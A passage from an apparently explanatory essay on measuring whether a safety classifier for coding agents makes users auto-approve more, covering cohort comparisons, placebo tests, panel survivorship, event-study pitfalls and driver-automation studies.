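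Some differences, such as how cautious people are by temperament, will remain unmeasured. The March to May cohorts offer a partial check because their members joined before the classifier existed. At three months of tenure, May's joiners were at 37%, while the drift alone would have brought them to 29 + 4 = 33%. The launch could not have attracted these people, yet they show the same 4-point effect. If only the cohorts from June onwards had departed from the trend, a change in who joined would be a more likely explanation, although the classifier might also affect only people who start out with it.

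### Did anything else change at the same time?

The 4 points also include the effects of any other changes since the launch. Comparing users at several tenure levels can reveal some of these effects. In the table, July's joiners are 10 points above January's at every tenure from zero to four months, so each of those columns gives an effect of 4 points. The comparison stops at five months because January's joiners already have the classifier by then. If the company released a better model in September and auto-approval rose by another 3 points, the estimates for July's joiners would be 4, 4, 7 and 7 points at zero, one, two and three months, because they reach two months of tenure in September.

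A safeguard whose effect grows as people use it could produce the same pattern. June's joiners help distinguish the two explanations because they reach three months of tenure in September. If the model caused the pattern, their estimates will be 4, 4, 4 and 7. If the safeguard's effect grows with use, their estimates will be 4, 4, 7 and 7, the same as for July's joiners. Estimates can differ between columns even when the comparison is sound, because a safeguard may affect newcomers and experienced users differently, as in the example of earned trust.

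This check can't separate the safeguard's effect from that of another change made on the same day. For that, Bloom recommends a comparison series, which in education comes from similar schools that didn't adopt the reform. A company might launch its classifier in the command-line version of an agent but not yet in the desktop version. Suppose auto-approval among desktop users at three months of tenure ends up 3 points above its own projection. Then only 1 point of the 4-point rise among command-line users would be due to the classifier.

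The desktop version helps only if the other changes affected both versions equally and the classifier didn't affect desktop users. The second condition could fail if people who use both versions carry habits from one to the other.

### False launch dates

An analyst can test the procedure by pretending that the launch happened earlier. She picks a month when nothing was launched, projects the drift from the preceding cohorts and calculates the "effect" as before, using only data from before the real launch. Since no safeguard launched that month, the result should be close to zero.

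Suppose she has 24 cohorts that reached three months of tenure before the launch. Her method estimates the drift from six cohorts and projects it five months ahead, so each test needs 11 consecutive cohorts, and she can test 14 false launch dates. If the 14 estimates all lie between −1 and 1, an effect of 4 points is well outside their range. If they range from −5 to 5, an effect of that size could easily be chance. If they cluster around 2, the drift is probably speeding up, and projecting it as a straight line will exaggerate the safeguard's effect.

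These tests matter because standard formulas can greatly overstate how certain a result is. In *How Much Should We Trust Differences-in-Differences Estimates?*, Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan (2004) invented laws at random and looked for their "effects" on American women's wages. A conventional analysis found a statistically significant effect for up to 45% of the invented laws, when it should have done so for about 5%. The analysis ignored the similarity between wages in one year and the next. Neighboring cohorts are also similar, since they read the same news and start with nearly the same product.

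More sophisticated methods still need placebo tests. Coglianese and Fang (2026), in *An Evaluation of Difference-in-Differences Methods Using Placebo Event Studies*, ran more than 134,000 of them on American states with 13 methods. No method was always best, and precision depended at least as much on the state as on the method. Estimates were more precise for large, varied states such as Texas than for unusual ones such as Alaska. They advise researchers to run the tests on their own data. A method that works well for one coding agent product may therefore work badly for another.

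A young product has few false launch dates to compare with the real one. With 14 false dates, the estimate for the real date would be the largest of the 15 about one time in 15 even if the safeguard did nothing, so the test can't provide very strong evidence. Anthropic's published curves of auto-approval and interruptions cover people who joined over about five months, which is too short for even one test of this kind.

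As a further check, Baicker and Svoronos suggest searching the whole record for the date with the largest break instead of assuming that it was the launch. If the largest break came in September, something else probably had a bigger effect than the classifier. Neither check helps if the company released a new model on the day of the launch, because the false dates show only how much the results vary when nothing special happens.

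### Days, sessions or prompts?

So far the comparison has measured experience in months since joining. The number of sessions or prompts reflects practice more closely, but a safeguard can change how many sessions people start and how many prompts they see. If it does, users matched on those numbers before and after the launch will differ in other ways.

Suppose the classifier in our example also answers half of the prompts. Before the launch, a typical user has 20 sessions and sees 100 prompts a month. After it, the same user finds the agent more convenient and has 25 sessions a month, but sees only 50 prompts. For simplicity, we assume auto-approval still follows the pattern in the table, so the true effect is 4 points.

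| Users matched at | Time since joining, before / after the launch | Gap between January's and July's joiners | Estimated effect after subtracting drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 / 3 months | 10 points | 4 points |
| 60 sessions | 3 / 2.4 months | 8.2 points | 2.2 points |
| 300 prompts | 3 / 6 months | 19 points | 13 points |

Users who joined after the launch need six months to see 300 prompts, three months longer than users who joined before it. At 3 points a month, the extra time adds 9 points to the gap, which the analyst mistakes for risk compensation. Matching users on sessions instead causes a smaller error in the opposite direction.

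Time since joining is the safest measure of experience because a safeguard can't change it. Even the number of days on which someone used the agent is less safe, since people may use the agent more often if a safeguard makes it more convenient.

When users are matched on time, those who joined after the launch will have seen fewer prompts at three months. If prompts themselves make people less attentive, these users may read each one more closely. The estimate includes this as part of the safeguard's effect, which is right for a company deciding whether to keep the safeguard. A researcher studying how people respond to feeling protected would have to separate that response from the benefit of seeing fewer prompts. Matching on the number of prompts seen can't do this, because it compares people who have used the agent for different lengths of time.

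Calendar time still has a weakness, which is that it mixes heavy and light users. If each new cohort uses the agent a little more than the last, the extra practice becomes part of the drift. But a sudden rise in use caused by something other than the safeguard, such as a price cut, would bias the estimate. The analyst can check for a sudden rise by plotting sessions per month for each cohort, but she shouldn't simply adjust for it, because the safeguard may have caused some of it.

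### A difference between groups

Suppose a developer called Ben joins in July and behaves like the average member of his cohort. In October he puts 39% of his sessions on auto-approve. The comparison implies that people like him would have reached 35% without the classifier. Ben learned to supervise an agent that already had the classifier, so he settled at a higher rate but didn't become less careful when it launched.

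Ben may not know the classifier exists, but it could still affect him. For example, he might see fewer accidents and come to trust the agent sooner. If his extra auto-approval raises the risk, this would meet the stricter definition of risk compensation, in which protection causes riskier behavior, but not the everyday idea of someone who relaxes because she feels protected.

People like Ben matter most to a company that wants to know how users will supervise agents in the long run, because they will eventually make up nearly all of its users. The estimate is less useful for predicting what would happen if the company removed the classifier. Ben's auto-approval might not fall by 4 points, since he never had to learn which commands the classifier was catching for him. His cohort also can't show how Maya reacted in June, after three months of using the agent without a classifier.

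## Does following the same users over time solve the problem?

To see how Maya reacted to the classifier in June, an analyst can compare her behavior before and after the launch. A dataset that follows the same people over time is called a panel. Comparing each person with themselves removes lasting differences between people who joined at different times, but some users leave, and those who stay gain experience as time passes.

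### Comparing users with themselves

In an invented example, Lena auto-approves 20% of her sessions when she joins, and Omar auto-approves 38% when he does. Both rates then rise by 3 percentage points a month. An analyst compares Lena's rate when she joins with Omar's rate six months after he joins, which is 56%. The analyst divides the 36-point gap by six and concludes that each month of experience adds 6 points. Following either user over time would have given the correct figure of 3.

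To do this for many users at once, researchers give each person a separate starting level, called a fixed effect, in a regression. This accounts for everything about a person that stays constant, including temperament and joining date, but not for changes such as a promotion or a move to a riskier project.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, used fixed effects to study 802 developers at a software company whose management wanted to double output with AI. Before they adopted the AI tools, early adopters were already submitting nearly two standard deviations more pull requests than their colleagues. In a comparison of adopters with non-adopters, this earlier difference would have looked like an effect of the tools.

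Following the same users also helps when studying the effect of a safeguard. If those users auto-approve more as soon as the safeguard launches, the increase can't be due to a change in who signed up.

Fixed effects need several observations of each person. He and colleagues left out the 238 developers who were active for fewer than three months. In a study of a coding agent, a similar rule would exclude everyone who tried the agent briefly and gave up.

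### When users leave

Survivorship distorts long-tenure data because they contain only the users who stayed. Suppose 100 people join. Half are cautious and auto-approve 10% of their sessions, and half are permissive and auto-approve 40%. Within six months, 80% of the cautious users and 10% of the permissive ones leave.

| Situation | Cautious users | Permissive users | Average auto-approval |
|---|---|---|---|
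| At sign-up | 50 | 50 | 25% |
| After six months | 10 | 45 | 34.5% |
| After six months, if only 40% of cautious users leave | 30 | 45 | 28% |

The average rises from 25% to 34.5% although nobody has changed. With a panel, the analyst can avoid this mistake by calculating how much each person changed, which is zero here, instead of averaging over whoever is active each month.

The last row shows how survivorship can also bias an equal-experience comparison. If the classifier reassures cautious users and more of them stay, average auto-approval at six months will be 28% instead of 34.5%, which would hide 6.5 points of real risk compensation. An analyst can detect this by checking whether retention changed at the launch, especially among users who started out cautious.

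On Reddit, survivorship made users appear to post more as they gained experience. The average number of posts per active user rises with tenure because people who post less leave earlier. *Averaging Gone Wrong* split each yearly cohort by how long people stayed and found that long-term users had always posted a lot, while those who left early had posted less from the start.

Departures can also hide a real change. People who wrote longer comments on Reddit tended to leave sooner, which partly hid the growth in comment length among those who stayed. With coding agents, cautious developers may leave because the approval prompts annoy them, and permissive ones may leave after an agent deletes their files. We don't know which effect is larger.

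### Do long-standing users succeed more because they have learned?

*Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) compared newer and more experienced users of Claude during one week in February 2026. People who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a conversation that Claude judged successful. The gap was about 3 points among conversations about the same narrowly defined tasks, and about 4 points after also accounting for the model, the type of use and the country.

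The researchers think people may learn to use Claude better through practice. Their main evidence is that experienced users succeed more often than less experienced users even within the same task, so the gap isn't just due to experienced users choosing easier work. Experienced users also bring Claude more demanding work on average.

But the researchers name two other explanations. Early adopters may be more technical, and people who keep using Claude may be those whose tasks suit it best. The researchers had no data on people who had signed up a year earlier but had since stopped using Claude. They argue that their controls rule out simple versions of these explanations, and they expect later data to distinguish them more clearly from learning.

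The controls can't rule out every form of selective dropout. Suppose that among people with the same kind of task, half succeed in 60% of their conversations and half in 80%, so newcomers average 70%. If 70% of the less successful half and 30% of the more successful half leave, those who stay will average 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 80 = 74%. They will be 4 points ahead of newcomers with the same kind of task without having learned anything.

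A one-week sample also can't separate the effect of experience from the effect of joining date. In the earlier equations, the gap reflects α − γ (the effect of experience minus the effect of joining later) plus any effect of departures.

The results concern success rather than supervision, but they also bear on how much people delegate. Long-time users went back and forth with Claude more and handed over whole tasks less often. Among Claude Code users, however, auto-approval rises with experience. Both patterns could come from learning, if people learn to collaborate in some settings and delegate in others, or from differences between early and late adopters.

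*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) followed individual employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. Comparing each employee with themselves over time removes the effect of lasting differences in ability between employees. It doesn't show how their supervision changed, or how much of the gain came from practice rather than better tools.

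### Keeping the same users, or reweighting them

One remedy for survivorship is a fixed panel, which includes only people who were active throughout the study. A study by He and colleagues used one to check whether the rise in output at their company came from a change in who was writing code. Average output per developer roughly doubled, and among the 246 developers active throughout, it rose 2.3-fold, so a change in staff can't explain the increase.

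A fixed panel includes only the people who stayed. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied activity logs from 800 devices that ran JetBrains programming software and were active in both October 2022 and October 2024. The researchers classified 400 devices as AI users' because they had used JetBrains' AI assistant every month from April to October 2024. The other 400 had never used it. People who tried the assistant and gave it up were in neither group.

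People who stop using AI tools may supervise AI differently from those who continue. Sergeyuk and colleagues interviewed five developers, including an experienced engineer who had stopped using AI tools. The engineer preferred taking responsibility for their own work to studying someone else's solution and convincing themselves it was correct. If careful checkers are more likely to quit, a fixed panel of AI users will contain too few of them.

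A fixed panel can also mismeasure change when people quit because of their experience with the agent. For example, 100 users might all start by auto-approving 25% of their sessions. The agent then deletes files belonging to 20 of them, who cut their auto-approval to 5%, and 10 of these soon quit. The other 80 users rise to 30%. The average across all 100 is still 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 5 = 25%. But the fixed panel includes only the 90 who stayed, and their average is 27.2%, so users appear to have become more permissive.

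The analyst can also give more weight to the remaining users who most resemble those who left. Half of the 20 users who lost files stayed, so the analyst counts each of those 10 twice. The average is then (80 × 30 + 20 × 5) / 100 = 25%, the correct figure. In the first example, where 20% of cautious users stayed, each of them would count five times and each permissive user 1.11 times, which also gives an average of 25%.

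Weighting works only if the company has recorded whatever made people leave. If it doesn't know whose files the agent deleted, it can't tell which of the remaining users should count twice. Weighting also makes the estimates less precise, because in the first example 10 cautious people have to represent 50. If everyone who lost files had quit, nobody would be left to represent them.

It can also be hard to tell who has left. *Averaging Gone Wrong* points out that people often take long breaks from online communities and come back, and that one person may have several accounts. If Maya changes jobs and gets a new company account, she will appear in the data as an experienced user who left and a new user who auto-approves like someone with a year of practice.

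### Experience and calendar time still advance together

Even if nobody leaves, a panel can't separate the effect of experience from that of calendar time, because both increase together for each user. A fixed effect for each user accounts for when they joined, but the data still identify only α + π, the combined effect of one more month of experience (α) and one more calendar month (π).

A company can face the same difficulty when it tries to explain a change in supervision. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved by a human without comment stayed at about 50%. The researchers also compared each developer before and after adopting AI, and found that developers' approvals without comment rose faster than their reviews with comments.

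Following the same reviewers over time would not by itself show why human reviewers commented less, because several things changed over the same months. Reviewers gained experience with AI-written code, which may have made them less thorough. The number of pull requests per reviewer also doubled, which may have left them less time for each one. The share of pull requests reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%, and human reviewers may have commented less because they felt protected by the automated review, which would be risk compensation.

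He and colleagues also tried to measure whether new AI models had raised developers' output. They added a step to their regression for each of three model releases, then tested the method with a false release in August 2025, when no new model came out. The false release appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. The researchers concluded they couldn't separate the models' effects from the general rise in AI use over the year.

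### Did code reviewers change with experience or with the date?

Yu and colleagues found that reviewers approved more of the agents' pull requests as they gained experience, and tried to separate the effect of experience from that of the date within each person. They measured experience as the number of reviews a person had done, which doesn't grow by the same amount every day. For each of 343 reviewers, they fitted a logistic regression that estimated the chance of approval from the review's place in that person's sequence of reviews and its date in days since January 1.

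The average coefficient was +0.11 for experience and −0.007 for calendar time. Yu and colleagues conclude that the rise in approval came from experience and that calendar time contributed little.

But the two coefficients may be in different units, so their sizes aren't directly comparable. Yu and colleagues don't mention rescaling either predictor. If they used the original units, 0.11 is the effect of one more review and −0.007 is the effect of one more day. A reviewer who gained no experience for 100 days would then see her log-odds of approving a pull request fall by 0.7, which roughly halves the odds. If she had approved 30% of pull requests before, she would now approve about 18%. For anyone who reviews less than once every 16 days, the date would have a larger effect than experience.

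The typical reviewer in the study had done 17 reviews. We can work out what the coefficients imply for someone who starts at 30% approval and spreads 17 reviews evenly over 100 days.

| Units of the coefficients | Effect of 16 more reviews on log-odds | Effect of 100 more days on log-odds | Approval at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews and days | +1.76 | −0.70 | About 55% |
| Standard deviations of each person's reviews and dates | +0.35 | −0.02 | About 37% |

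If Yu and colleagues rescaled both predictors as in the second row, calendar time contributed little. The first row implies a rise of about 25 points, much more than the 14.5 points they found between reviewers' earliest and latest reviews. Rescaling could explain the gap, but so could a few extreme estimates that distorted the averages. Someone with 17 reviews and a 30% approval rate has approved only about five pull requests, which is very little data for estimating two effects. Yu and colleagues report no standard errors for the average coefficients.

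The direction of the effects is better evidence. The experience coefficient was positive for 65% of the 343 reviewers (about 223). If positive and negative coefficients were equally likely, we would expect about 172, with a standard deviation of about 9. The date coefficient was positive for 46%, which is close to an even split. But the method can't estimate these coefficients for reviewers whose decisions never vary, so the researchers left out 52 who never approved a pull request and 5 who always did. The 223 reviewers with a positive experience coefficient make up about 56% of all 400.

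Even a clearly positive coefficient is hard to interpret, because the method relies on people reviewing at an uneven pace. If someone reviews exactly one pull request every three days, her review count and the date contain the same information. If she instead does ten reviews in a week, none for a month and then ten more, her count rises quickly during the busy weeks, when the date hardly changes, and stays the same during the break. The experience coefficient therefore mostly reflects changes within busy periods, and the date coefficient mostly reflects changes across breaks.

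Habituation that wears off could produce the same result. If a user's attention fades during each busy week and recovers during the break that follows, the experience coefficient will be positive and the date coefficient negative, even though she may be no less careful after six months than at the start.

Ordinary code review could also have this effect. A reviewer might comment on a pull request, wait for the agent to fix it, and approve it the next day. If the comment and the approval count as separate reviews, approvals will tend to come late in each busy period, and the next period will start with comments again.

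Another approach is to compare people who do different numbers of reviews per month, assuming that calendar time affects them all equally. Suppose one reviewer does 20 reviews a month and her approval rate rises by 5 points a month, while another does 5 reviews and his rises by 2 points. The extra 15 reviews go with an extra 3 points, or 0.2 points per review. Experience then explains 4 of her 5 points and 1 of his 2, which leaves 1 point a month for calendar time. The assumption would be wrong, and the estimates with it, if people review more because their team has begun to trust the agent.

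He and colleagues used differences in AI use to study developers' output, and their estimate depended on how they accounted for calendar time. In a model that allowed for a single shift in output when management set its target, adopting AI and continuing to use it was associated with a 72% rise in output by April 2026. The estimate fell to 46% when they allowed output to shift separately in each calendar month. They also warn that productive developers may use AI more because they have more work to do, so the association doesn't prove that practice caused the gain.

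### Sudden switches can look like gradual change

Following individuals can also show whether they change gradually, which an average can't. Auto-approval among Claude Code users rises slowly from about 20% of sessions to over 40%, which Anthropic interprets as trust building up steadily. But the average could climb smoothly from 20% to 40% without anyone's behavior changing gradually, if 20 out of every 100 users auto-approved everything from the start and another 20 switched from never to always at different times over their first 750 sessions. Trust could still build up gradually in each person and trigger a switch once it passed a certain level, as in the earlier example where Maya stops reviewing after 160 harmless prompts.

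Psychologists have found the same problem in studies of learning. In *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, Smith and Ell (2015) simulated 50 learners who each jumped from guessing to nearly perfect answers, but at different times. The average rose slowly and steadily, although no individual learner improved that way. Aligning the learners by the moment each one improved made the sudden jump visible. The same method revealed a jump from 56% to 97% correct in data from people who had learned to sort striped patterns into two categories.

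Averaging can distort the shape of a curve even when individuals do change gradually. People get faster at a task with practice, and psychologists once described this improvement with a formula called a power law. *Refining the Law of Practice*, by Evans, Brown and colleagues, attributes the power law to averaging across people whose own improvement fits an exponential curve better. Some people fit neither formula, because their improvement doesn't slow steadily.

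The switch to auto-approval can slow over time even if experience doesn't change anyone's chance of switching. Suppose half of 100 users have a 50% chance of switching each month and the other half have a 5% chance. About 28 people will switch in the first month, 15 in the second and 9 in the third, because those most inclined to switch do so early.

Lining up users by the moment they switched can make the change look larger than it was. Smith and Ell point out that this can happen because performance just before a jump must, by definition, fall below the chosen threshold. Their simulations showed almost no exaggeration when people went from guessing to nearly perfect performance. The risk is greater for a developer whose auto-approval rate varies between 60% and 90% from month to month. If the analyst defines a switch as the first month above 80%, this developer will appear to have switched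 even if nothing lasting has changed.

If a classifier raises average auto-approval among 100 users by 4 points, all of them may have relaxed slightly, or 4 may have stopped approving actions manually. The difference matters for safety because those 4 would depend entirely on the classifier unless they watched the agent as it worked or reviewed the results afterwards. The analyst can tell which happened by comparing each user's auto-approval before and after the launch.

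## Can getting used to the safeguard be told apart from getting used to the agent?

Comparing the same users just before and just after the launch can show an immediate reaction, but Maya may not react in June. She may start to rely on the classifier only after it has blocked a few commands, and then rely on it a little more each month. Over the same months she gains experience with the agent, which can raise her auto-approval too. An analyst can partly separate these two effects because they started at different times for different users.

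### Two clocks

For people like Ben, who joined after the launch, tenure with the agent and exposure to the safeguard start at the same time and are always equal. The company can't tell from these people's data alone which of the two is changing their behavior, however many of them it observes.

For earlier users, exposure is the time since the launch. In September, Maya has six months of tenure and a developer who joined in January has eight, but both have three months of exposure. Their exposure advances with the calendar, so if the company released better models over the summer, an analyst who looked only at earlier users couldn't tell whether the models or the classifier made them relax.

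### What each group shows

Before the launch at the invented company, auto-approval rose by 3 points a month within each cohort, and the drift was 1 point a month. Suppose the classifier has no immediate effect, but after the launch auto-approval rises by 3.5 points a month within each cohort, and the drift among cohorts that joined after the launch is 1.2 points a month.

Let δ be the effect of one more month of exposure, Δπ the change in the monthly calendar trend at the launch, and Δγ the change in how much each new cohort differs from the previous one because of who joins.

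Each month adds a month of tenure, a calendar month and a month of exposure for Maya and other earlier users. Their monthly rise therefore goes from α + π to α + π + Δπ + δ, which gives

δ + Δπ = 3.5 − 3 = 0.5.

For later users, the analyst compares cohorts at the same tenure. July's and August's joiners both have two months of exposure when they reach two months of tenure, so the effect of exposure cancels, even if it doesn't grow in a straight line. The drift goes from π + γ to π + Δπ + γ + Δγ, which gives

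Δπ + Δγ = 1.2 − 1 = 0.2.

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes the new calendar trend:

δ − Δγ = 0.3.

If the make-up of new cohorts keeps changing at the same pace as before the launch, Δγ is zero and each month of exposure adds 0.3 points, or 3.6 points after a year with the classifier. But other explanations fit the same two measurements.

| Assumption | Effect of exposure (δ) | New calendar trend (Δπ) | New trend in who joins (Δγ) |
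|---|---|---|---|
| Who joins keeps changing at the old pace | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| The calendar trend stays the same | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Exposure has no effect | 0 | 0.5 | −0.3 |

The last row could be true if better models made everyone relax faster while the classifier's growing reputation attracted more cautious developers each month. Sign-up questionnaires could show whether that was happening.

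A one-time change in who joins doesn't cause this problem. If the launch attracts cautious developers and every later cohort starts 5 points lower, the differences between those later cohorts stay the same. But in the equal-experience comparison, those 5 points would look like an effect of the safeguard.

The subtraction also assumes that a month with the classifier affects Maya and Ben equally. The analyst can check this by comparing the monthly rise in both groups at the same tenure. If the rise is 3.5 points for people who joined in March and 3.8 for those who joined in July, the July group, who started out with the classifier, are probably adjusting to it faster.

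### Comparing users at the same tenure

The effect of exposure also appears among users observed in the same month, as in these September figures from the invented company.

| Joined in | Months of tenure | Months of exposure | Auto-approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 6 | 3 | 41.5% |
| April | 5 | 3 | 39.5% |
| May | 4 | 3 | 37.5% |
| June | 3 | 3 | 35.5% |
| July | 2 | 2 | 33.2% |
| August | 1 | 1 | 30.9% |
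| September | 0 | 0 | 28.6% |

Each additional month of tenure is associated with 2 more points of auto-approval between users who joined in March and those who joined in June. Between the June and September joiners, it is associated with 2.3 more points, because those two groups also differ in exposure. The difference is again 0.3 points.

However, everyone in the lower half of the table is new, and new users often change fastest, so their steeper rise could be an ordinary effect of inexperience. The analyst should therefore compare them with users who had the same tenure before the launch. In May, users with one month of tenure were at 26% and those with two months were at 28%, a gap of 2 points. In September, the gap between the same tenures is 2.3 points. The shape of the experience curve can't explain the extra 0.3 points, because both comparisons use the same tenures.

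The same precaution applies when following a cohort over time. Suppose January's joiners rise by 3 points a month in the spring and would have slowed to 2 by the summer without the classifier. If the classifier and the new calendar trend together add half a point, the analyst sees the rise slow from 3 points a month to 2.5 and concludes that something made these users more careful. She can avoid this mistake by comparing how much each cohort rises between its third and fourth months of tenure. For January's joiners that was April to May, before the launch, and for March's joiners it was June to July, after the launch.

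An effect of 0.3 points a month is hard to detect. If cohorts vary randomly by about half a point, as in the earlier example, a comparison of two cohorts before the launch with two after it has a standard error of 1 point. For tenures one month apart, the effect is less than a third of the standard error. For tenures seven months apart, it is 2.1 points, about twice the standard error. The company would need users with at least seven months of tenure before the launch, and then have to wait seven more months. A slow change in who joins would also build up over that time.

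### When everyone eventually gets the safeguard

Economists face a related problem in event studies, which follow people, firms or regions that receive a policy on different dates. A company could create similar data by giving a classifier to one team in March and to another team in May. An analyst would then estimate how each team's auto-approval changed in each month before and after the team got the classifier.

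If every team eventually gets it, this analysis has no unique answer, as Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess (2021) show in *Revisiting Event Study Designs*. Let τ*ₘ* be the estimated effect *m* months after a team gets the classifier, with negative *m* for the months before and the last month before set to zero. For any number κ, the effects

τ*ₘ* + κ(*m* + 1)

fit the data equally well, once the estimates for teams and calendar months adjust. As with tenure, a trend over calendar time and a fixed difference between teams can together imitate a straight-line effect.

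In their example, one group receives a treatment in period 2 and another in period 4, and the outcome rises by one unit per period in both groups. The treatment may have no effect, with the groups starting at different levels and sharing a common trend. The same outcomes could also be due entirely to the treatment, if people begin to respond before they receive it.

If we assume that nobody responds in advance, the data from before the treatment determine the common trend, which rules out the second explanation. The calculation for the invented company also makes this assumption. If the company had announced the classifier in February and users had started to relax in anticipation, the pre-launch trend of 3 points a month would already include part of the classifier's effect.

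This assumption isn't enough to estimate the effects of long exposure. In March and April, only one team has the classifier, and the other shows what would have happened without it. From May onwards both teams have it, so no untreated team is left for comparison. Estimates for longer exposure then depend on further assumptions, such as that the classifier affects both teams in the same way.

A simpler regression, which records only whether a team has the safeguard, can miss growing risk compensation altogether. Borusyak and colleagues work through a case with three periods, in which group A gets the treatment in period 2 and group B in period 3. The regression's estimate is

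A's effect in period 2 + ½ × B's effect in period 3 − ½ × A's effect in period 3.

Suppose a classifier raises auto-approval by 2 points in a team's first month and 6 points in its second. The estimated effect is then 2 + 1 − 3 = 0, even though the classifier made both teams less careful. The estimate is wrong because the regression compares team B with team A while team A is still adjusting to its own classifier.

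Borusyak and colleagues avoid this by using only untreated observations to estimate the differences between teams and between months. From these estimates they predict what each treated team would have done without the treatment, and they count the difference between its actual behavior and that prediction as the effect.

### Evidence from drivers

Drivers offer a useful comparison because they can start using partial automation decades after they start driving. Partial automation steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. If someone who has driven for 20 years starts using it, the first month adds almost nothing to her driving experience but takes her from beginner to regular user of the automation.

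In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) lent ten volunteers a Volvo S90 for four weeks. They could drive manually, use adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and following distance, or use Pilot Assist, which also steers. Cameras recorded how often the drivers disengaged, defined as handling electronics or taking both hands off the wheel. Disengagement increased over the weeks with Pilot Assist. With adaptive cruise control alone, it was similar to or lower than during manual driving.

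The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which ran the trial with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, later corrected errors in the video coding. According to the correction in *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), drivers were more than 3 times as likely to be disengaged after a month with Pilot Assist as they were at the start, and 17 times as likely to have both hands off the wheel.

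The second figure needs careful interpretation. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) analyzed the same ten drivers again together with 19 others. It found that the odds of hands-free driving with Pilot Assist in the second half of the month were 17 times those in manual driving and about 10 times those with Pilot Assist in the first half (95% confidence interval 3 to 33). The amounts of driving were also small. The ten drivers' usable highway footage contained 1.6 hours of Pilot Assist in the first half, about half a minute of it hands-free, and 1 hour in the second, less than four minutes of it hands-free.

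Comparison with manual driving helps to separate getting used to the automation from getting used to the car or the cameras, since getting used to the car or the cameras would affect manual driving too. The follow-up study measured the share of time drivers spent on distractions such as eating, grooming or handling a phone. It divided the drivers into three groups because Volvo updated the software twice during the study.

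| Group | Hours of Pilot Assist, first / second half | Time distracted in manual driving | Time distracted with Pilot Assist | Extra increase with Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, before both updates | 1.6 / 1.0 | 12.1% → 16.8% | 5.7% → 18.8% | 8.4 points |
| B, between the updates | 2.4 / 0.6 | 12.8% → 9.6% | 7.4% → 24.7% | 20.5 points |
| C, after both updates | 18.0 / 7.9 | 15.2% → 18.7% | 31.8% → 33.7% | −1.6 points |

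Groups A and B became more distracted with Pilot Assist, but group C was highly distracted from the start. The second update had strengthened the warnings to hold the wheel, so an analyst might conclude that a better safeguard had immediately made drivers careless.

But the researchers had also changed which drivers they recruited and how they trained them. Group C's drivers had to drive at least 100 highway miles a week, and their training emphasized the benefits of the automation. Reagan says in IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) that the team couldn't be sure the software caused the differences between groups.

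Group C may also have adapted before the first half ended. Its drivers used Pilot Assist for an average of two hours in that half, compared with about 16 minutes in the entire month for group A. The published version of the study, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025), suggests that frequent driving on roads where the system works well may explain the early distraction. Measuring exposure in weeks hides this difference in experience between the groups.

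The comparison with manual driving has a weakness too, because drivers chose when to use the automation. Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023) addressed this in *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation* by telling 30 commuters not to use it on one randomly chosen day each week. None of them had used partial automation before, and the study lasted six to eight weeks. On days when they had a choice, drivers used automation less in heavy traffic and other difficult conditions. They did more unrelated tasks with automation than when they chose to drive manually, but not significantly more than on the days without automation, so part of the difference came from when they chose to switch it on.

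Texting and fidgeting increased over the weeks, but there was no sign that they increased faster when drivers used automation. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *A Multi Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior*, a summary of the same project, suggests that drivers may have become more comfortable multitasking in the research cars. Without manual driving for comparison, the researchers could have wrongly attributed the increase to exposure to automation.

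This result deserves more weight than the increases in groups A and B because it comes from 124 hours of automated driving and a better comparison. It doesn't rule out an effect of exposure, since the commuters had practiced with the automation and taken a road test before the study period. Warnings from the automation also became more frequent over the weeks. These warnings can't occur in manual driving, so the days without automation can't show whether the increase came from drivers getting used to the automation or to the car.

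Longer exposure might have a larger effect. Dunn, Dingus and Soccolich (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Technology*, studied 50 people who drove their own cars for a year and 120 who each borrowed one for four weeks. With automation on, the owners had 1.8 times the odds of doing a visual or manual task unrelated to driving. The borrowers did more such tasks when driving manually. Dunn and colleagues propose that drivers first test the automation cautiously, then rely on it too much, and may eventually become inattentive or drowsy. But people who buy such a car may have trusted automation from the start, so comparing them with borrowers has the same weakness as comparing long-time users of an agent with newcomers.

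IIHS also describes a study of how drivers get used to a safeguard itself. Fourteen people who had never used partial automation drove a Tesla for a month. Its Autopilot system showed a reminder when they didn't move the steering wheel enough, and escalated to louder alarms if they ignored it. Between the first and fourth weeks, reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, while escalations fell by 64%. Drivers also looked away from the road more often around the time of the reminders.

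Like Ben, these drivers first used the automation and its safeguard on the same day. The fall in escalations still suggests that they were learning about the safeguard, specifically how long they could wait before nudging the wheel. If they had only come to trust the car more, they would probably have ignored more reminders and caused more escalations. But only 72 reminders escalated during the month, and one driver caused 12 of the 16 that ended with Autopilot locking the driver out, so a few people may account for much of the change.

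## Which experiments measure the effect of experience directly?

In the studies of drivers, and in most of the usage data on agents, people decided for themselves when to start and how much to practice. An experiment can make some of these decisions at random. A company can randomly choose who gets access to an agent first or who spends three months with a safeguard, although it can't immediately give anyone a year of practice. Researchers at Google developed influential designs of this kind to find out whether people learn to ignore ads.

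### How Google measured ad blindness

People who often see poor ads may gradually stop clicking on them, which is known as ad blindness. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* why an ordinary trial has trouble measuring this. Changing the number of ads affects clicks immediately, often by much more than learning does. If the season or a product update changes this immediate effect even slightly, that change can be larger than the entire effect of learning. They found it "basically impossible" to correct for such changes with a statistical model.

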